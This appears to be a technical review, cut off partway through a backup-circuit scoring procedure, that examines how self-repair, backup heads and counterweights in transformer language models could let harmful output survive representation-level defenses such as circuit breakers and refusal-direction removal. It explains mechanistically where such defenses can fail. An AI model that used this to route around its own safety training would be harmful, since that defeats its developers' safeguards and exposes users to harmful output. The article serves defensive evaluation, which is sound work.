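# Self-repair and redundant pathways in language models as routes around representation-level safety defenses

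## What a representation-level defense changes, and what could go around it

A language model turns a prompt into an answer by computing many intermediate values, called activations. When the answer is harmful, some of those activations carry the harmful content before the model has written any of it. A representation-level defense is a safety measure that changes or removes these activations, instead of training only on the model's outputs. Ordinary refusal training works on the outputs by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests. The computation that produces the harmful answer remains in the model, and anyone who gets past the refusal can still use it.

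Defending a model's internal representations is appealing because people can word a harmful request in countless ways, while a network presumably has far fewer ways of computing the harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues, roughly, that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on which attack produced it, so a defense that targets the representation should also hold against unforeseen attacks. That works only if the network has one such representation, or if training reaches all of them. Experiments on damaged networks give some reason for doubt. When researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts often make up some of the loss, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes. Harmful output might survive in the same way, through computation that the defense did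 not change.

### Residual stream, components and logits

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a running vector, often a few thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads it and adds its output to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) work on each token separately. A component is anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a whole layer, one head or a single neuron inside an MLP. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next.

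Components only add their outputs, so the final vector is a sum, and each logit is also a sum if the rescaling is held fixed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this to split a logit into contributions from each component. A component's direct effect is how much its output raises or lowers the logit without passing through other components. This excludes effects through later components, as when an early head writes a fact that a later head reads. The total effect includes both. Researchers measure it by ablating the component, letting everything downstream recompute, and comparing the outputs.

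Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which removes what is specific to the prompt and keeps whatever the component always adds. Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other text, so later layers receive a familiar kind of vector with the wrong content. None of these methods is neutral. Zeros can substantially change the norm of the residual stream, and Rushing and Nanda show a head for which zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been pushing that logit up. Resampling is noisy because the result depends on which text supplies the replacement, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

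One would expect the total effect of removing a helpful component to be at least as large as its direct effect. Its own share disappears, and components that relied on it may break as well. Often the total effect is smaller, and Rushing and Nanda turn the gap into a measure:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

In one example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that changes later in the network made up for 0.3 of the lost 0.5.

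### How representation rerouting works

Representation rerouting, the training method behind what Zou and colleagues call circuit breakers, uses two sets of text. The "circuit breaker set" holds harmful material in many categories, which the researchers generated with an uncensored language model. The "retain set" holds text that the model should go on processing as before: ordinary conversations, questions that tend to provoke needless refusals and, for a model that already refuses well, some examples of refusals. If the harmful text makes such a model refuse, its activations are those of a refusal, and training would target the refusal instead of the harmful behavior. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests and kept only the harmful answers.

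Training compares two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen. The other has small trainable add-ons (LoRA adapters, low-rank matrices that adjust a layer's weights) in every linear layer from layer 0 through layer 20. The researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which has 32 layers, and compared the copies at layers 10 and 20. On harmful text the loss is

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(original activation, new activation))

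Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. At first the two copies are identical, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. Training turns the new activation away from the old one until the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. The max (a ReLU function) keeps the loss from falling below zero, so turning the activation further does not reduce it.

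On harmless text, the retention loss is the distance between the two activations, so it penalizes any change. The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting and retention losses. At step t of T, rerouting has weight α(1 − t/2T) and retention has weight αt/2T, so all the weight is on rerouting at the start and the two are equal by the end. Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral and trained for 150 steps, which took about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

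Llama-3's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and Mistral's fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. These averages cover nine kinds of attack and harmful requests made without any attack. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) soon argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that such tests overestimated the defense's robustness.

The loss reduces the cosine similarity between the new and old activations, but this doesn't necessarily remove the harmful representation. Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a new activation at right angles to the old one still has 4,095 dimensions to point in, and no term in the loss removes harmful content from those dimensions. In the extreme case, rotating every activation by 90 degrees would reduce the cosine to zero while preserving all the information. However, the layers above 20 keep their original weights,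 which fit the old activations. This is presumably why the rerouted model tends to produce incoherent text.

In another respect, rerouting constrains the model more than ablating a head does. Anything the early layers compute about a token must move up through that token's residual stream, so it passes layers 10 and 20, where the loss applies to the whole vector. Being spare does not exempt an attention head in layer 15, because its output is part of the vector that training redirects at layer 20. Ablating one head, by contrast, leaves the other heads intact. A finding about ablation therefore does not automatically hold for rerouting, or the reverse.

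### Two neighboring methods

Removing a single direction is simpler than rerouting. If r is a vector of length 1, the edit replaces each activation x with x − (x·r)r, which removes x's component along r and leaves the rest unchanged. In two dimensions, with r along the horizontal axis, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) point out in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that this rule is the same for every input, whereas a rerouted model recomputes its detour on each forward pass.

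Work on refusal made single directions prominent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) concluded that refusal depended on one direction in each of 13 open chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) disputes this, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that a single direction separates refusal from general abilities less cleanly in reasoning models. The disagreement matters for any defense of this type because a projection removes one dimension among thousands and leaves anything the model also encodes elsewhere.

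Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is more similar to rerouting. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge from models, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test for that knowledge. RMU also pairs a loss on the text to forget with a loss that holds other activations in place. But RMU moves activations toward a chosen target, while rerouting only specifies the direction to move away from. RMU's forget loss is the squared distance between the current activation and the target. In the first version of the paper, where the method was called CUT, the target was the original activation plus a shift from "expert" toward "novice" on the topic. The later version, as Zou and colleagues describe it, uses a fixed random direction with a large norm. When Zou and colleagues tried an RMU-style loss in their own setup, training failed to converge.

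RMU is also more local, because *The WMDP Benchmark* computes the loss at one layer and updates only that layer and the two before it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes the method for perturbing activations regardless of which features they contain.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

If a model with one of these defenses still produces harmful text, several quite different things could have happened, and not all of them are redundancy.

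Self-repair is a change in later components, with the weights fixed, that offsets part of the effect of an ablation. It occurs within a particular forward pass and does not by itself imply that the model has a spare circuit. If an ablation shortens the residual stream, the final rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and Rushing and Nanda count this as self-repair. A component that lowers a token's logit in the intact model can also offset an ablation, by lowering the logit less once the component that raises it is gone. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers do this.

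A dormant backup is a component that has little or no effect in the intact model but matters once a primary component is missing. Self-repair through a dormant backup involves a second computation. A parallel route is also a second computation, but it already contributes to the output in the intact model. It can keep making the same contribution after the damage, so a behavior can survive through a parallel route without any self-repair.

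A new route exists only after further training has changed the weights, so finding one is no evidence that the network contained it before. Rerouting never rewards harmful text during its own training, so the pressure to build a new route would more likely come from later fine-tuning.

In non-triggering, the defense fails because the representation it acts on never appears, so no other part of the model has to take over. The adapters learned to redirect the activations that the circuit breaker set produces, and on text that produces different ones, the original computation may run as before. Zou and colleagues' results suggest that coverage is uneven. They trained separate versions on six categories of harm. Each did well on its own category, but versions trained on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalized less to the others than those trained on a broad one such as illegal activities.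 The point at which the breaker triggers also varies. When the researchers gave Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer, its activations at layer 10 and above diverged sharply from the original model's while it was still processing that opening. With one of the prompts they tried on Mistral, the breaker triggered only after the model had begun to write.

| | Do the weights change? | Does it need a second computation? |
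|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | No | Not always; rescaling or a released counterweight can be enough |
| Dormant backup | No | Yes, one with little or no effect until the primary component is gone |
| Parallel route | No | Yes, one that already contributes |
| New route | Yes | Yes, one that training has built |
| Non-triggering | No | No, the original computation runs as before |

Activations can help distinguish these cases, which an attack's success rate cannot do. Zou and colleagues note that activations show whether a circuit breaker has triggered. If a rerouted model writes harmful text while its activations at layers 10 and 20 still point the same way as the original model's, the defense did not act, so the output is not evidence of a backup. If the activations are orthogonal to the original ones and the model still writes harmful text, the text depends on something other than the old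 representation. That could be a second computation, or the same information in a form that later layers can still use.

### Why testing one part at a time misleads

The obvious test misses dormant backups. For example, a network might output the larger of two numbers, max(p, b), with p = 3 and b = 2.

| What is removed (set to 0) | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| p | 2 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 0 |
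| p and b | 0 | 3 |

Someone who tests the parts singly finds that removing p lowers the output by 1 and removing b changes nothing, and would expect removing both to lower it by 1. Removing both actually lowers it by 3. The single tests understate the role of both parts, because p was supplying the entire output of 3, and b made up for 2 of that when p alone was removed.

A transformer could produce this pattern by addition. Suppose one component writes p and a later one writes max(0, b − p), so their sum is max(p, b). With p = 3 and b = 2, the later component writes 0 while p is present and 2 once p is removed. On Rushing and Nanda's measure, the direct effect of p is 3 and the output falls by 1, so self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. If the output were p + b instead, b would be a parallel route. The output would start at 5, removing p alone would lower it by 3, removing b alone would lower it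 by 2, and removing both would lower it by 5, the sum of the single effects.

Suppose we add a third number, n = 2, which the output ignores. In the intact network, b and n look the same on every measurement of one unit at a time. They have the same value, and removing or slightly nudging either one doesn't change the output. They differ only after p is removed, when removing b lowers the output by 2 and removing n still has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this. Models can exist in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component have identical activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects, so no score computed from those measurements can separate them. How often trained networks contain a perfectly dormant backup is an empirical question.

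GPT-2-small, an early and much-studied language model, can lose attention heads that help with a task and still favor the right answer by nearly the same margin. The model can complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads help write "Mary" to the output. Gong and colleagues report that ablating all three changes the lead of the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

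For a defense, the output that remains after a removal matters more than how much the removal reduced it. Suppose the toy network writes harmful text whenever its output is above 1.5. Removing p lowers the output only to 2, so the harmful text still appears, even though p was its source in the intact network. A developer who had searched the intact network for other parts to remove, one at a time, would have missed b. Testing combinations would catch it, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2-small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

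### Compensation cuts both ways

Self-repair can preserve a refusal like any other output. If two components contribute to a refusal, the second can keep the model refusing after the first is removed. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in two small chat models, where some features that contribute to refusal stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed. Compensation can also work against a defense. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. Ablating 3% of these heads to make the models safer brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. The paper offers self-repair as one explanation for why ablation alone falls short of the best results, but does not measure how much of the shortfall it accounts for.

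## Ablation experiments that revealed self-repair, and what explains it

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect because two ways of measuring a layer's importance gave different results. They wanted to automate ablation studies by having a program remove parts of a network one after another and record what broke. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters and the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They tested it on Counterfact, a dataset of 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally.

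For each prompt, the experiment measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest, and how far that logit fell when the layer was ablated. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. Outside the late layers, the two measurements were hardly correlated.

To find out where the difference came from, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and measured the direct effects of all the later layers again. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit by more than it had in the intact model, while the effects of the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they admit that the name doesn't quite fit, because the answer's logit still falls on average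 after an ablation.

After the ablation, the late MLP layers also pushed the answer's logit down less than they had in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues call the downward push "erasure."

They then repeated the procedure for every layer and prompt, adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. When they ablated middle layers, these changes offset about 70% of the lost direct effect. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. When they ablated early layers, much of the compensation came from later attention layers. At layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLP layers suppressing the model's answer less.

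It matters whether a later component stops cancelling a removed component or replaces it, because the consequences differ, as McGrath and colleagues show with a toy network. One part writes x, another writes f, and the output is x + f. If f is always −x, the output is zero whether or not x is removed. If f is instead zero while x is intact and supplies x's old value once x is removed, the output stays at that value. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only the second case had any output to preserve.

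The experiment also showed that self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so should favor networks with backup components. The researchers who first saw backup heads in GPT-2-small suspected that dropout had produced them, but Chinchilla-type models train without it, and this one still compensated. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by accident, so networks benefit from tolerating the loss, but they did not test this. They also did not establish whether layer 20 restored only the effect on the answer's logit or also the information that layer 18 would have passed to other layers.

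### Single heads on ordinary text

Because removing an entire layer is a large change and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data, The Pile. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which can also be negative. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.7, self-repair is −0.7 − (−0.5) = −0.2. They treat such cases as breakage, in which later components do worse because the head is missing.

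Most heads have a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens. To avoid averaging over tokens where a head has little direct effect, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model they tested showed self-repair.

The repair was partial, so removing a head usually still made the model's predictions worse. Self-repair was also very noisy. For the same head, it could be far smaller than the direct effect on one token and larger than the direct effect on another, in which case the model predicted the correct token better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these had no clear relationship to how much removing it hurt predictions. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same lack of correlation when ablating layers, and Rushing and Nanda had hoped that ablating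 single heads would give cleaner results. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism or follow simple rules.

For a safety defense, this spread matters at least as much as the average, because a defense has to hold on individual prompts. Even if average repair is 30%, the model could recover completely on some prompts.

### Rescaling by the final normalization

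Some of the repaired heads were in Pythia-1B's last layer. In Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so no other head or MLP takes a last-layer head's output as input. Only the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's norm, could respond to the ablation.

If S is the divisor in the intact model and S′ the divisor after the ablation, then for a last-layer head

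change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shortens the residual stream enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.19 is self-repair, although no other component has changed its output. A 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss of the head's contribution because it acts on the entire logit, which is 20 times as large.

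The residual stream tends to get shorter because components that favor the same token write in similar directions. Ablating one removes some of the shared length, and its replacement is unlikely to point the same way. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, again using its top 2% of tokens. The stream got shorter (S/S′ above 1) on about 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, about 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

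Rushing and Nanda estimate the overall size of this effect at around 30%. For each of a head's top tokens, they divided the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect, clipped the ratio to between 0% and 100%, and then took the average. They clipped the ratios because some were enormous. As they point out, an average of 30% could also mean that normalization repaired more than the entire direct effect in 30% of cases and nothing in the others. The paper also gives 30% as a share of self-repair, which differs from a share of direct effect. They recommend treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists.

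Rescaling does little to help blocked behavior survive. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from any constant the model adds afterward, so it can't move a token from second place to first. It makes the model more confident in whatever the remaining components already favor. If they favor the harmful answer, a parallel route is responsible for that preference, and rescaling only amplifies it.

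The size of a disturbance also can't explain every case of compensation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a hybrid vision model with disturbances of the same size and position but unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content. Because this was an image model, the result only suggests that the same may be true of language models.

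### Neurons and heads that suppress

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons. Suppose that one component adds x to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to that component's output by adding −0.7x. Removing the component also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x, and the measured self-repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It occurs only if the neuron responds to the component itself. If both responded to some earlier third component instead, the neuron would still subtract 0.7x after the removal.

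They looked for such neurons in the last MLP layer of four models. The neuron that repaired the most usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model, and that effect became less negative after the ablation. A few neurons could have a large effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, a single neuron made up for 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

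Different neurons did the repair on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. Anti-erasure explained only part of the repair. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer changed slightly, in both directions, and many of these changes canceled out. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron had typically been pushing the token down.

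Attention heads can also suppress predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7, a head in GPT-2-small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 lowers that word's logit, which keeps the model from copying earlier words too confidently. This mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's impact on the model. It also produces self-repair, because L10H7 has nothing to suppress once an overconfident copying head is ablated. In a narrow task, this accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

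Copy suppression and backup can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks both in Pythia-410M as ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, are removed one at a time. By the tenth removal, copy suppression had almost vanished, while the net response of the backup heads had grown. A second experiment left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connection to selected later heads. Copy suppression weakened as expected, but the backup heads contributed about the same as before or slightly less. Their response to the full ablation must therefore depend on more than direct input from the retrieval heads, perhaps on changes in the components in between.

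### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis, which they call speculative, about why networks self-repair. Under this hypothesis, each layer refines a rough prediction of the next token in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to make the same refinement. The earliest one makes it and leaves a signal that it has been made, so the later ones don't repeat it. Ablating the early head removes the signal, so a later head makes the refinement instead.

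Self-repair may happen because heads contribute less when their job has already been done, and more when it hasn't. Some heads do respond to their own output this way. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's input, the head contributed less, and its contribution shrank further when they added three or five times the output. The backup heads in GPT-2-small's name-identification circuit also fit this explanation, since they do the primary heads' job on other kinds of text.

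But not every head behaves like this, and some strengthened their output when they received it as input. Rushing and Nanda noticed, though only anecdotally, that heads which look up the previous token or continue a repeated pattern don't seem to get repaired. They suggest these jobs are so basic that the model has heads dedicated to them. Other jobs may be too complex for several heads to perform separately.

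Of the proposed explanations, iterative inference would be the most serious problem for a representation-level defense, because it is the only one that requires a second component that can produce the answer. If it held for harmful content, another component could produce that content when the defense blocked the one that usually does.

### Why deletion can't tell a backup from a counterweight

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) proposes that much of what looks like a reaction to damage is already present in the intact model. A counterweight is a component that opposes another in the intact model, so weakening the other component also reduces that opposition. Anti-erasing neurons and copy-suppression heads are examples. The paper proposes that most components reported as backups are also counterweights, and that researchers couldn't see this because they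 had only deleted components outright.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an early component writes a value p, which is normally 3. In one network, a later counterweight writes −0.7p. In another, a later backup writes nothing unless p drops below 2, in which case it makes up the shortfall.

| p | Counterweight writes | Output with counterweight | Backup writes | Output with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
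| 3 (intact) | −2.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 (deleted) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both networks, comparing only the top and bottom rows shows the later component rising by about 2 when p disappears. Rushing and Nanda's measure gives self-repair of 2.1 for the counterweight and 2 for the backup. Yet the output falls to zero in the counterweight network and is still 2 in the backup network. Lowering p in steps distinguishes the two, because the counterweight changes linearly, whereas the backup stays flat and then starts to rise.

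### Measuring the dose

Ahmad and colleagues wanted to lower a signal in steps, so they needed a task in which they could measure how much signal a component carried. They gave four chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) short factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it answered correctly for both statements, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right answer minus that of the words for the wrong one.

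In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, carried much of the verdict. When they replaced the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement, the combined margin on a true and a false statement fell by 53% to 57%. In Llama, the core was a single neuron, and the margin fell from 7.78 to 3.67.

They then put every possible setting of a core neuron on one scale. Let m be the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to the value v gives a dose of

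λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives λ = +1, the intact model. Setting it to 4 gives λ = 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false. Setting it to 2 gives λ = −1, where it signals the opposite answer at full strength.

The usual ablation methods also produce doses on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. In the example, zero ablation gives λ = 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, so a researcher who meant to remove the neuron's signal would instead push it well past the value for the opposite answer. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average when the data are balanced, but individual pairs can be far off. If a neuron's activations on the two statements are 4.2 and 3.8 and its average over the dataset is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of +5. Ahmad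 and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their own data. With resample ablation, replacing a true statement's activation with one from another true statement changes almost nothing, while using one from a false statement comes close to a full swap.

Uneven doses might explain some of the noise in the earlier studies. If each token receives a different dose, the measured repair will vary even when the network responds by a fixed rule. But Ahmad and colleagues did not rerun the experiments on The Pile, so it is unknown how much of the noise comes from uneven doses.

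### A straight-line response

With the dose under control, they measured how later units responded. They had picked these units beforehand, from the weights alone, because their output makes words for truth or falsity more or less likely. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 54 were single MLP neurons, and most of the others were directions in the output of attention heads. A unit's contribution, E, was how much the verdict margin fell when they replaced the unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, holding the core at matching doses. E includes everything the unit does through later components. Earlier studies had measured direct effects, which are less informative for components further from the output. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this is why those studies found compensation only in late layers.

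The contributions roughly followed

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is what the unit contributes at λ = 0, when the core carries no signal about the answer, and γ is the strength of the unit's coupling to the core. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. If γ is positive, the unit passes the core's signal along, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay.

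One neuron in Mistral's layer 31 has an own value of −0.393 and a γ of −0.398. In the intact model it contributes their sum, about −0.79, so it works against the correct answer. It contributes about −0.39 at λ = 0 and about zero at λ = −1. Someone who deleted the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by about 0.4 and could easily report it as a backup that had switched on, when it was still working against the correct answer, about half as strongly.

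Of the 81 units, 68 had a γ that differed reliably from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained from 65% of the variation at the new doses in Mistral to 91% in Llama (out-of-sample R² of 0.65 to 0.91). They fit this well only when each unit had separate values for true and false statements. With a shared value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each unit's average.

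Other results suggest that γ reflects the network itself and not just the experiment. A unit's coupling tended to be stronger the more closely the core's output matched what the unit reads, as measured from the weights alone (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The weights did not show whether a unit was a counterweight or a relay. The same units responded in the same way in the base models, before any chat training.

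Ahmad and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-2-small's name-identification task, for which other researchers had already identified the relevant heads. Seven of the ten heads that the core could influence responded to it linearly, and all seven were counterweights, including several known backups. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the strongest coupling, about seven times that of the next head. One head responded nonlinearly, apparently because it received most of the core's signal through L10H7. When the researchers controlled L10H7 together with the core, that head's response became linear.

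### How far the dose law reaches

All the evidence from the four chat models comes from one true/false task, measured at a single token. Writing a harmful answer takes hundreds of tokens, and nobody has shown that the law holds for such answers. The 52-to-16 split also depends on how the researchers chose the units, so it is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general.

"Law" is also a strong word for the linear fit. The two test doses lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth, which many other curves would also capture. A quadratic curve left only about a sixth of the straight line's weighted squared error, but it hardly changed the estimates of γ, so the line is a fair approximation. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the line overshoots. An activation that representation rerouting has turned at right angles to its old direction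 may well lie outside the range where anyone has checked the line.

Ahmad and colleagues write that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. This would be a dormant backup, the kind of component Gong and colleagues set out to find.

A unit can be both a counterweight and a dormant backup. For example, a unit with an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −0.5 contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the intact model, so removing it changes nothing. Once the core carries no signal, the unit contributes 0.5. This makes it a dormant backup by the definition used here, even though its coupling to the core never changed. Several units in Llama come close to this pattern, but their contributions are only about 0.001 to 0.002. A component with a fixed coupling can therefore look inactive before the damage, but weakening the core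 slightly would be enough to expose it.

### Why 30% and 4.5% can both be right

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether the final normalization could be producing their counterweights, and concluded that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they examined. This percentage and Rushing and Nanda's 30% measure different things, so the result does not refute theirs.

Rushing and Nanda compared rescaling's effect on the whole logit with the direct effect of the head they had removed, while Ahmad and colleagues compared its effect on one unit's contribution with the total change in that contribution. Suppose rescaling amplifies everything by 2%. A logit of 10 gains 0.2, which is 40% of the direct effect of a head that contributed 0.5. A counterweight contributing −1 goes to −1.02. If its contribution changes by 2 in total, the change from rescaling is 1% of that size and in the wrong direction,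 because it strengthens the counterweight's opposition. Rescaling pointed the wrong way in half of the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. It also can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one, a change that many of their units underwent at large enough doses.

The interventions also differed. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with something unrelated, which tends to shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues moved the core toward its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten it. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream got longer as the dose increased. Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not carry over to deletions, where normalization has a real effect that needs to be controlled for. The check was also small, covering one unit and 50 pairs of statements in each of three models.

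Some defenses delete a direction from a model's activations, which is closer to what Rushing and Nanda studied. Rescaling may still explain partial recovery in those cases, regardless of what we learn about counterweights.

### What standing opposition would mean for a defense

If most compensation is the release of existing opposition, the danger to representation-level defenses is smaller than ablation studies suggest. In the counterweight network above, self-repair offset 70% of the direct effect of p, yet the output still fell to zero, so a defense can work completely even when the self-repair score is high.

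A released counterweight also can't supply information it never had. When an ablation sets the core to a value unrelated to the prompt, a counterweight that follows the dose law loses the information it got from the core. It can still contribute information about the right answer only if that information reached it another way. Any correct answers that remain must therefore depend on parallel routes, or on a backup that the dose law doesn't describe.

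The true/false experiments fit this picture. In the three models that Ahmad and colleagues examined most closely, the average verdict was still correct after a full swap, even though the core now signaled the opposite. In Gemma, a single counterweight supplied 31% of the margin that remained on true statements. In Llama, the strongest counterweight supplied under 2%, so the surviving verdict must have come almost entirely from elsewhere. In Qwen, the strongest counterweight still worked against the correct answer.

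A developer who finds a backup for harmful output should remove it along with the primary component, but removing a counterweight would be a mistake wherever the primary component survives. In the table's intact counterweight network, deleting the counterweight raises the output from 0.9 to 3. Ablation scores can be nearly identical for backups and counterweights, so a developer who relies on them alone could remove components that were suppressing the harmful output.

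Standing opposition would also be easier to find. A developer could weaken the targeted representation slightly and see which components respond, or use the weights to rank likely candidates before changing anything. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that the model is releasing this kind of opposition when refusal partly recovers after someone deletes a refusal direction, but they present no evidence for this. They say their account would be refuted in any setting where a component with almost no coupling in the intact model compensates once the primary component is gone. Finding such a component requires removing the primary one first.

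## Experiments that look for backup circuits after the main one is removed

### The name-identification circuit

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2-small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. GPT-2-small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

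A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, dropping any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. Some detect that "John" has appeared before, and others use that signal to steer later heads away from John. Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three main ones are L9H6 (head 6 in layer 9), L9H9 and L10H0. Two more heads, L10H7 (the copy-suppression head) and L11H10, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

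Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out the name movers. They used mean ablation over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name should come next. Other heads then took over copying the right name, and eight of these are now called backup name movers.

Backups make it hard to tell when a description of a circuit is complete. A circuit that omits them can match the intact model perfectly and still behave differently from the model once heads are removed. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike when the same heads are knocked out of both. Their own circuit, which included backups, failed the hardest versions of this test.

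### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the search for backups into a general procedure, which they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher has to supply a primary set, here the three main name movers. The procedure then scores every other head:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the whole primary set and use the damaged model's output as the new baseline.
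3. Ablate the head as well and measure the change from that baseline.
4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3, and rank the heads by the difference.

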